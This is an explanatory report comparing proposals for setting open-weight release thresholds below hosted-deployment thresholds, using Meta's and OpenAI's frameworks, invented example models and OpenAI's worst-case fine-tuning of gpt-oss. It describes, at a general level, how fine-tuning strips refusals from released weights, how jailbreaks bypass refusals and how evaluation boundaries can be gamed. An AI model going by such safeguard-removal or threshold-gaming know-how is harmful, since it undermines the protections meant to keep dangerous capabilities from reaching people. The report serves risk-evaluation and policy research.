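# Proposals for how far open-weight release thresholds should sit below deployment thresholds

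## What does it mean for one release threshold to sit below another?

In hosted deployment, an AI model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an application or an API, the interface other software uses to send requests and receive answers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can then download, run and change the model.

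Many developers set limits on how dangerous a model may be before they hold it back or add protections. Some researchers and developers think the limit for publishing weights should be stricter than the limit for hosting the model, but they agree far less on how much stricter. A few proposals quantify the gap, while many only call for one.

### From hosted access to published weights

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call a release open share the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but the weights alone are enough for them to adapt it to new purposes, including harmful ones.

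Developers also have options in between. They can filter dangerous requests and answers on a hosted model, or restrict access to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, such as security researchers. They can also release a model in stages, watching for misuse before each expansion of access. Solaiman arranged the options as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes each point on it as a trade of control against openness. Some experimental schemes are hard to place on this gradient, such as splitting a model so that part of it runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, which Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

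Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Until then, a developer can update filters, cancel accounts, look for abuse or shut the system down, but it can do none of this to the copies that other people hold after release.

A staged release may still end with the weights being published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese company Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model. Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

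### Capability, risk and safeguards

Developers write their limits into safety frameworks, which commit them to particular protections once a model reaches a particular level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as typically structured around if-then commitments. The "if" is usually a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model can do or can help a person do. The evaluation group METR (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

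Some frameworks set several thresholds, which divide models into risk tiers. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical", and Microsoft uses low, medium, high and critical. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its tiers on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. The steps between tiers need not be equal. In Microsoft's tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a medium-risk model gives an existing expert some help with a known threat. A high-risk model gives meaningful help to an expert working on a novel threat, or to a person with a general scientific education working on a known one. These descriptions rank the tiers but don't measure how far apart they are.

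A developer may still deploy a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company deploy a High model once its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines the traditional terms inherent risk, the level before protective measures, and residual risk, the level that remains after them. Capability is only a proxy for either, and models with the same capability can carry very different residual risks depending on the safeguards around them. A developer that decides to host models up to a certain capability is therefore relying on its filters, its account checks and its ability to intervene later.

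Publishing the weights removes most of what it was counting on. Casper and colleagues set out the three relevant facts:

- Users can remove safeguards. They can simply switch off external filters, and they can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The best tamper-resistant training that Casper and colleagues knew of had withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams attacked it.
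- Nobody can monitor use centrally, since the model no longer runs behind one company's API.
- Publication is irreversible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, the company went back to the previous version. It has no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

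*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. In some cases, hosted models differ from released ones only in degree. Tse and colleagues concede that customers can also override a hosted model's guardrails if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

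### The margin, and five ways to count it

A developer's deployment ceiling is the highest level of capability or risk at which it will still host a model. The margin is the distance from that ceiling down to the highest level at which it may publish weights. Tse and colleagues hold that developers must set this margin differently for open weights, but they give no number for it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give one of the few stated sizes. They suggest keeping well below the level of human experts, especially for models intended for open release, and offer "halfway to human expert levels" as an example.

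A threshold set "halfway" to expert performance depends on the scale and where it starts. If experts get 80% on a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, halfway is 40% measured from zero but 52.5% measured from guessing. Even a simple figure needs a unit and a starting point, and the proposals use at least five units.

The margin between the two thresholds can be a number of tiers. For example, a developer might host models rated up to "high" but publish weights only for those rated up to "moderate". The margin can also be a number of points on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or a ratio of training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model). The EU's AI Act already sets a training compute threshold at 10^25 operations, but crossing it gives the developer extra duties and does not prohibit publication.

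A fourth unit is months, which can measure two different delays. One is the lag between a closed model and an open-weight model reaching the same level of capability. Casper and colleagues, citing earlier estimates, put this lag at 6 to 12 months for the leading open models. The other is a developer's own delay in publishing a particular model's weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening hosted access.

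The last unit is expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success,

and then scale the total by an exposure multiplier for the form of release. Where an attack has several stages that must all succeed, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the separate stages.

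A hypothetical model, Heron, shows why these units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Heron attempts a simulated cyberattack with five stages and succeeds at each stage 70% of the time, given that the earlier ones worked. Its developer will host nothing more capable, so the deployment ceiling is 70%. The developer sets the limit for releasing weights 20 points lower, at 50%, a level that an earlier version of Heron reached. In this example, there are 10,000 attempts a year and each success causes $100,000 of harm. The example excludes any baseline harm and any multiplier for the form of release.

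| Unit | At the deployment ceiling | At the limit for weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Risk tier ("high" runs from 40% to 80%) | High | High | None |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^25 operations | 1 × 10^25 operations | A factor of 4 |
| Date reached | September | January | 8 months |
| Expected harm per year | $168 million | $31 million | $137 million |

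The harm figures come from raising each stage's success rate to the fifth power, so 0.7^5 is about 0.168 and 0.5^5 is about 0.031. If the developer raises its ceiling to 90% and keeps the 20-point margin, the limit for weights rises to 70%. The margin in tiers goes from none to one, because 90% falls in "critical". The margin in expected harm triples to about $422 million, because 0.9^5 is about 0.59.

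The capability gap set by a compute limit or a time lag changes for other reasons. If a better training method brings the next model to 70% with only 10^25 operations, a rule that allows the release of weights trained with up to 10^25 operations permits a model at the original ceiling. If progress doubles in speed, an eight-month lag that used to correspond to 20 points corresponds to about 40.

The same problem arises with real models, even within a single test. Anterola and colleagues compile results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, each averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The two models would be level if the margin were measured in average steps or in months, but far apart if it were measured in completed attacks. Ten runs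 is a small sample, and Anterola and colleagues note that two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The results also depend on how much text the model may process during a run, so a margin in benchmark points means little unless the developer also fixes that limit.

No unit has displaced the others because those that track risk more closely are harder to measure reliably. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that training compute is easy to measure early on but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability is a better proxy but harder to measure, and direct estimates of risk are highly unreliable. They advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. The same procedure could produce a margin by starting from the additional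 harm that publication may cause and working back to a number of points at one particular ceiling. That number would need revising whenever the ceiling moved.

### Lowering the limit or changing the measurement

A developer can be stricter about releasing weights in two ways, which discussions of the margin often fail to distinguish. It can lower the limit and still measure as-released capability, meaning what the model can do as published. The halfway figure from Raman and colleagues is an example. Or it can keep the same limit and measure a more dangerous version of the model to estimate worst-case capability, meaning what a skilled and well-resourced party could achieve with the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took this second approach for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and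 cybersecurity.

The two methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose Heron's developer has two smaller models and the original limits of 70% for hosting and 50% for weights. Model A scores 55% as released and 65% after hostile fine-tuning, so it fails under the lowered limit but passes the worst-case test, which still uses the 70% limit. Model B scores 45% as released and 75% after fine-tuning, so it passes under the lowered limit but fails the worst-case test. If *c* is as-released capability, *u* is what fine-tuning adds, *L* is the deployment ceiling and *m* is the margin, the lowered limit requires *c* ≤ *L* − *m* and the worst-case test requires *c* + *u* ≤ *L*. The two rules agree on every model only if *u* always equals *m*.

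The same margin between the two thresholds probably does not suit models of every size. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so a margin sized on a small model could be too narrow for a large one.

The worst-case test also has a weakness, because it keeps the deployment threshold unchanged. If Heron's developer accepts 70% for hosting only because its filters stop most attackers, then 70% is the wrong threshold for a version without filters. Model A would pass at 65% and still leave more residual risk than the hosted Heron. The comparison is sound only when the threshold describes what users can obtain from the hosted system, or what would be acceptable without safeguards. Fine-tuning a model in the laboratory also doesn't measure the effects of losing oversight, or of being unable to withdraw the model when better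 tools appear two years later.

That is an argument for using both methods, as Tse and colleagues do. They want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, and to treat an open-weight model as crossing a threshold at a lower as-released capability than a proprietary one. But part of their reason for the lower threshold is that more people will be able to modify the model, which overlaps with what the fine-tuning test already measures. A developer that applied both methods in full could count some of the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues do not explain how much of the danger each method should account for.

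Few developers have had to face that problem in practice. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. A developer that skips those tests can still lower its limit, but it has to choose the margin without knowing how much fine-tuning would add.

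## Is one risk tier the right margin?

The simplest margin is a whole risk tier. A developer that hosts models up to the "high" tier would publish weights only for models at least one tier lower. The developer would need no new measurements, because its safety framework already sorts models into tiers.

The one-tier rule follows from how some developers treat high-tier models, which they deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove most of those safeguards, which returns the risk to the level the developer judged unacceptable. So the developer can safely publish only models that need no safeguards, and those sit in the tier below.

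Meta and OpenAI imply this rule, while Z.AI and Concordia AI come closest to stating it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al.) proposes tiers of access but does not tie them to a limit for hosting.

### What Meta and OpenAI permit

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in the version of April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome Meta writes threat scenarios, which describe how someone could bring it about, and then asks how much a model would contribute before any safeguards. The answer places the model in one of three tiers. Meta (2025) had used nearly the same tier names, but with different consequences:

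| Tier | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Stop development.** | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Develop with mitigations**, and deploy only if they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
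| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it. **Do not release.** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. **Deploy with mitigations** that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. **Release.** | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. **Deploy.** |

Neither version sets a separate limit for releasing weights, but the 2026 version comes close. For a high-tier model, Meta requires stronger access controls to stop people stealing the weights or tampering with them. Protecting the weights from theft would make little sense if Meta also offered them for download.

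Meta also assumes a stronger attacker when it tests the mitigations for an open-weight release. An attacker with API access to a hosted model can try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around refusals, while one who has the weights can also continue training the model. A high-tier model could in principle pass this harder test, and Meta does not rule out publishing one that did, but a pass is unlikely because current models resist tampering poorly.

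Meta gives an example of what it would accept from a high-tier model in biology. On BioTIER, a set of requests, some of which seek information useful for developing biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them where a model's capabilities or deployment increase the risk.

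At the lower figure, an attacker could get unsafe answers to 60% of requests. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 94% of the time. A developer that considers this acceptable must be relying on something besides refusals, such as monitoring and account bans, or the difficulty of turning an answer into a weapon. Publishing the weights removes the first safeguard but not the second, so the case for a wide margin is weaker if the developer relies on the second. Meta does not specify how much each contributes.

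Meta's written policy has had a one-tier gap only since 2026. In the 2025 version, "do not release" covered hosted products as well as weights, and Meta restricted a high-tier model to a core research team, so the ceiling for both forms of release was moderate. Meta created the gap by raising the ceiling for hosting. The practical change may be smaller than the labels suggest, because Meta had also told staff in the 2025 version to reduce a high-tier model's risk to moderate, after which they could presumably release it. Meta redefined the tiers at the same time, so readers can't tell from the labels alone whether its limit for weights rose or fell.

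OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI deploys High models only with sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

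OpenAI describes three ways to protect a High model against malicious users. The model can refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, monitoring can catch misuse before the harm grows too large, and OpenAI can limit access to people it trusts. None of these protections works reliably once the weights are published. OpenAI also lists releasing weights as one of the changes that can make an existing safeguards report inapplicable, so approval to host a High model does not cover publishing it.

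The implied rule is therefore that weights can be released only if the model is below High. OpenAI followed this rule with gpt-oss, which it released after judging that even an adversarially fine-tuned version stayed below High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" from its framework because they had played no part in its decisions, leaving no named tier below High. The "tier below" now includes everything from a harmless chatbot to a model that barely misses the High threshold.

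### When the hosted ceiling rises

An open-weight threshold set relative to the threshold for hosted deployment moves whenever that threshold does. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was already rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also committed to deploying models like Astra "responsibly and broadly".

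Suppose a developer begins hosting Critical models because its safeguards have improved. The rule would then let it publish High models, which are one tier below. But those models are no safer to publish than before, because outsiders can still remove their safeguards. The reasoning behind the rule instead supports a fixed limit, under which a developer publishes only models that would be acceptable without any removable safeguards. For this developer, that limit is two tiers below the highest tier it hosts.

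The form of release can also change a model's tier. Under Meta's 2026 definitions, a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario is critical if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The same model might therefore be rated high if Meta hosts it and critical if its weights can be downloaded. A developer using a "one tier below" rule has to say which form of the model it is rating.

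### What changes in the yellow zone

Tse and colleagues, writing for Z.AI and Concordia AI in November 2026, sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable and the developer can publish the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, and the developer must restrict or stage the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release.

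They adapted the zones from a general framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. That framework manages yellow-zone models by checking who the users are, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. These measures all require the developer to control access to the model. Only safety training remains after the weights are published, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. An attacker can prompt the model itself to write those examples.

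For open-weight developers, they replace the lost controls with measures during training, measures by download platforms, and narrower forms of release. The developer can give vetted researchers and auditors access, open the model for specific uses, or host it through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. The last option puts the one-tier rule into practice, since the developer hosts a yellow model and publishes the weights of a green one.

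But Tse and colleagues do not permanently bar yellow models from publication. A staged release can end with the full weights, as it did for GLM-5.3, though they do not say which zone it was in. A yellow model can become green only if its risk changes, and delay alone does not change it. Society's defences, one of the four dimensions they use to set thresholds, might improve. The developer might also have removed hazardous material from the training data. Models trained on filtered data resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, although an attacker can still supply the missing information through documents or search tools.

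Developers should therefore give filtering some credit when they assign a tier, because its effect stays in the weights. The one-tier rule should exclude models that depend on removable safeguards but leave room for models with lasting safety improvements.

Tse and colleagues also make the margin larger than one zone. A green model must remain acceptable after hostile modification. They also set lower capability thresholds for open weights, so a model could be green for hosting but yellow for publication. The full margin is one zone plus the amount by which they lower the thresholds, which they don't specify.

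There is good reason to want extra room. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer cannot suspend the release, so everyone else has to respond.

The argument for a margin is strongest for deliberate misuse. Meta expects the risk of losing control of an AI system to be similar under every type of deployment, including internal use. Tse and colleagues leave that risk out because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Publication is still irreversible, which supports some margin for this risk even if users don't remove safeguards.

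### More steps between open and closed

Özcan and colleagues use tiers to decide who gets access and in what form. Most models could stay openly downloadable. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights. This arrangement is based on how dbGaP and UK Biobank share sensitive biomedical data. A stricter option would let researchers work with a model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any tier, and developers would not release them.

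They want AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to lead the work on thresholds. They do not number the tiers or say how far below the hosting limit any of them should sit, so their scheme has no one-tier margin.

Releasing weights only to vetted researchers could soften the jump at a tier boundary, since a model slightly too dangerous for public download would not have to be restricted to API access. That would preserve some of the outside scrutiny that Meta valued when it introduced its 2025 framework. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* credits independent assessments of its open models with helping the company anticipate risks. However, each approved researcher would hold a complete copy of the weights, and a single leak would turn a restricted release into an open one. A sandbox avoids this, but some interpretability research, which studies a model's internal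 workings, needs the weights themselves.

### How much risk does one tier represent?

The one-tier rule gives the right margin if the width of the tier matches the amount of risk that the hosted safeguards prevent. Two invented models show how far apart these amounts can be. As with Heron in the previous section, each model is tested on a five-stage simulated cyberattack, and we assume 10,000 attempts a year and $100,000 of harm per success. The high tier covers success rates of 40% to 80% per stage.

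Plover and Dunlin are both in the high tier. Plover scores 41%, just above the boundary with moderate, and Dunlin scores 79%, just below the boundary with critical. The developer may host both models with safeguards but may not publish the weights of either.

| | Plover | Dunlin |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per stage | 41% | 79% |
| Expected harm per year without safeguards | $11.6 million | $308 million |
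| Expected harm at the top of the moderate tier | $10.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Share of harm the safeguards must prevent | 12% | 97% |

Suppose Plover is the most capable model the developer hosts, and the developer publishes the weights of another model that scores 39%. The two models are a full tier apart, but their scores differ by only two points, or about $2.6 million of expected harm a year. Repeating the test could easily reverse their order. Now suppose the developer hosts Dunlin and publishes the weights of a model that scores 2%. The gap is 77 points, almost the width of two tiers. The developer has followed the same rule in both cases, with official limits 40 points apart, but those limits are a poor guide to the distance between the models people can actually use.

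Plover's safeguards need to prevent only about an eighth of the harm, while Dunlin's must prevent nearly all of it. A developer therefore relies on its safeguards to hold back at most one full tier of risk, and they may not be strong enough to do that.

Meta's biology figures allow a rough comparison, assuming that each refusal stops one attempt and that nothing else protects the hosted model. Safeguards that work 40% of the time would reduce the expected harm to the moderate limit only for models scoring up to about 44%. Safeguards that work 80% of the time would do so for models scoring up to about 55%. Both scores are well below the top of the high tier. The comparison shows that a developer can't infer the strength of its safeguards from the width of its tiers. It is not evidence that Meta's hosted models are unsafe, because it applies a biology test to an invented cyberattack and ignores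 monitoring.

If the safeguards are too weak for the tier, the hosted ceiling is too high. The developer should not be hosting Dunlin, and adjusting the limit for weights would not fix that. If the safeguards are strong enough to contain a critical model, the developer might reasonably raise its hosted ceiling, and the gap between that ceiling and the limit for weights should then grow beyond one tier. In both cases the right margin depends on how much the removable safeguards reduce risk, and it will equal one tier only by coincidence.

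The wording of a threshold can also change the width of the tier. Meta's 2025 version reserved the critical tier for models that would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected that the word was unclear, since another model or a small group of experts might be able to do the same thing. Read strictly, it would make very few models critical and the high tier very large. But Meta also counted an outcome as new if nobody could already achieve it at the same cost. A model that only made an attack cheaper might then count as critical, and the high tier would almost disappear.

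OpenAI's tiers have a similar problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and the Critical one as extremely high, which would make the High tier very wide. The commentary also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse must provide. Nobody can check whether the safeguards match the tier without knowing how wide the tier is and how much assurance is required.

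### Why coarse tiers may still be useful

A precise margin is of little use if a developer can adjust it whenever a release depends on it. A company can argue that 19 points is close enough to a 20-point margin, or, if the margin is based on expected harm, revise its estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. Under the one-tier rule, an auditor mainly has to check which tier the model is in and whether the company published the weights.

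*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports part of this argument. The Forum considers capability thresholds a good compromise and levels such as medium, high and critical effective proxies for risk. It also found that published biosafety thresholds were usually slight variations on the same core threshold. If so, outsiders could apply a tier rule to several companies without learning a new system for each.

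Meta's cybersecurity tests show how a company can make a tier harder to manipulate. They begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high for the planned deployment. It then delays that deployment until it has run more realistic tests, so uncertainty counts against release. Meta also promises to publish its reasons for a model's tier and to update them if, for example, it changes a closed deployment to an open release, and an auditor can check whether it has done both.

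A sharp boundary still gives developers a reason to land just below it. A model with a 13% chance of solving any challenge on a single attempt would solve about 75% of challenges if given ten attempts at each, but only about 50% if given five. Halving the number of attempts would therefore move the same model from the boundary to well below it. Meta's choice of ten attempts prevents this as long as Meta keeps it, but Meta offers the test as an example and expects its evaluations to change. In a category with 20 challenges, one lucky or unlucky result also moves the score by five percentage points.

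The companies also do not assign tiers by scores alone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that evaluation science could not yet give definitive figures for how much a model helps an attacker. It is much easier for an auditor to confirm that a company kept a high-tier model's weights private than to confirm that it was right to rate another model moderate.

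Comparisons between companies are harder still. Özcan and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company said might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the ability to help build weapons, so the two models may have belonged in different tiers. Outsiders had no common standard for checking whether they did.

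The one-tier rule does not limit how much risk accumulates across releases. Even an honest developer could publish one model after another just below the boundary. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases that each look acceptable, and they ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

These problems make the rule more useful as a minimum than as a measure of the margin. It can stop a developer from publishing a model that is acceptable only because of safeguards users can remove. The developer could then add a required distance below the boundary. If that distance were ten points on the invented scale, the developer could release weights only for models scoring 30% or less, and Plover's two-point gap would become at least eleven. Neither Meta nor OpenAI sets such a distance.

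## Can testing a fine-tuned worst case replace a fixed margin?

A developer can try to measure the margin, rather than choose it in advance, with the worst-case test from the opening section. It trains a private copy of the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, and publishes the original only if the copy stays below the deployment threshold.

The margin then equals however much hostile fine-tuning raises the model's score. Suppose the limit is 70% on some test. A model that gains 20 points from this training can be published only if it scores 50% or less beforehand, while a model that gains 2 points can score as high as 68%. A fixed margin of 10 points would be too narrow for the first model and needlessly strict for the second.

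Real models differ in this way. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much more dangerous capability Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models show once their safeguards are removed. The gap widened with model size, across models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

In an earlier comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, OpenAI argued that developers should test open models for the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including by fine-tuning. It did this kind of testing on gpt-oss in 2025.

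### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least $1 million for computing. They also assumed the attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

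That last assumption probably depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, also within a seven-figure budget.

The team trained the model in two ways. One taught it to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. The other aimed to raise its skill in a particular field. Both relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. The biology version trained on specialist material with a web browser, and the cybersecurity version trained on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser.

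OpenAI's framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research itself. The team did no special training for that category because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold and they did not expect a little more training to bring it up to that level.

They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what a user could get by bypassing the refusals. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune them.

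### What the extra training added

The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's model card. The two sets of results come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so small differences between them mean little.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts (the released model scored about 0%, because it refused) |
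| Specialist biological knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% or 80%, depending on the measure | Between the two figures |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% or 54%, depending on the measure | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
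| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | 0%, like every other model tested |

In biology, Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of specialist knowledge and scored lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

The largest measured gap was on the long written answers, where the score rose from about zero to above 20%. Much of that rise came from the model no longer refusing, so the released model may already have had much of the knowledge. A developer that started from a version without refusals would have measured a much smaller gap. The choice of starting version affects how wide the margin looks but not whether the model passes, because only the score after training is compared with the limit.

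The training made almost no difference in cybersecurity. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within statistical noise. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The trained model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found useful information with it in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The team tried several other ways to raise the score, including training on examples of successful solutions, but none added more than four points.

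An attacker can also keep trying. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that in private, for example when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many attempts would deter attacks on a live system where defenders might notice.

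For a single model, the measured margin was more than 20 points on one biology test and close to zero in cybersecurity, so no fixed number of points would have described both.

### The two questions behind the release

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level, even with OpenAI's own training methods.

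The other question was whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological capabilities available from open models. SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model it had for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out during the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in follow-up tests. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

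The comparison was uneven because only gpt-oss had received the hostile training. That probably exaggerated its lead over the other open models and so weakened the case for release. Wallace and colleagues still allowed that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. They also warned developers to consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could together reach High even if each added little. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025.

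When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already hosting ChatGPT Agent, a model it treated as High in biology. It required gpt-oss to stay below High even after hostile training. OpenAI therefore kept the one-tier gap described in the previous section and added the measured gap on top, so it did not quite use the single-limit scheme.

This combination avoids the weakness noted in the opening section, that a limit set for hosted models may rely on their filters. Models below High don't depend on those filters, and the fine-tuned test catches models that look safe as released but would reach High after more training.

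### What METR's review changed

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method before it ran the final experiments. METR, which published an account of its part in October 2025, read an early draft with results for a different model, o4-mini, along with details of the training data and records of test runs. It then met OpenAI's researchers and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations on catastrophic risk that would improve the tests and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between drafts of the paper, but said its conclusions did not change.

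Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA because much depended on that test. According to METR, o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss had beaten the experts on that test too, it would have been much harder to argue that the model was below High.

METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented:

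- OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and tested all the models again.
- It gave the model more practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill on which it was furthest behind the experts.
- It showed how performance changed when the model had more attempts, though METR noted that it did so for only one evaluation.
- It described the assumed attacker's money, skills and data more clearly.
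- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability.

These changes made the attempt stronger and the result easier to interpret. Without the extra practice, for example, a low ProtocolQA score might only have meant that OpenAI had not trained the model for that task.

The sixth recommendation called for clear criteria for rating a model High, including which expert scores the model would have to beat. METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgment. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

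Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on which expert score it is compared with. On the test of specialist knowledge, OpenAI gives one baseline of 63%, which four in five individual experts did not exceed, and another of 80%, based on the experts' most common answers. Every model it tested scored between the two, and outsiders don't know which baseline OpenAI uses for High.

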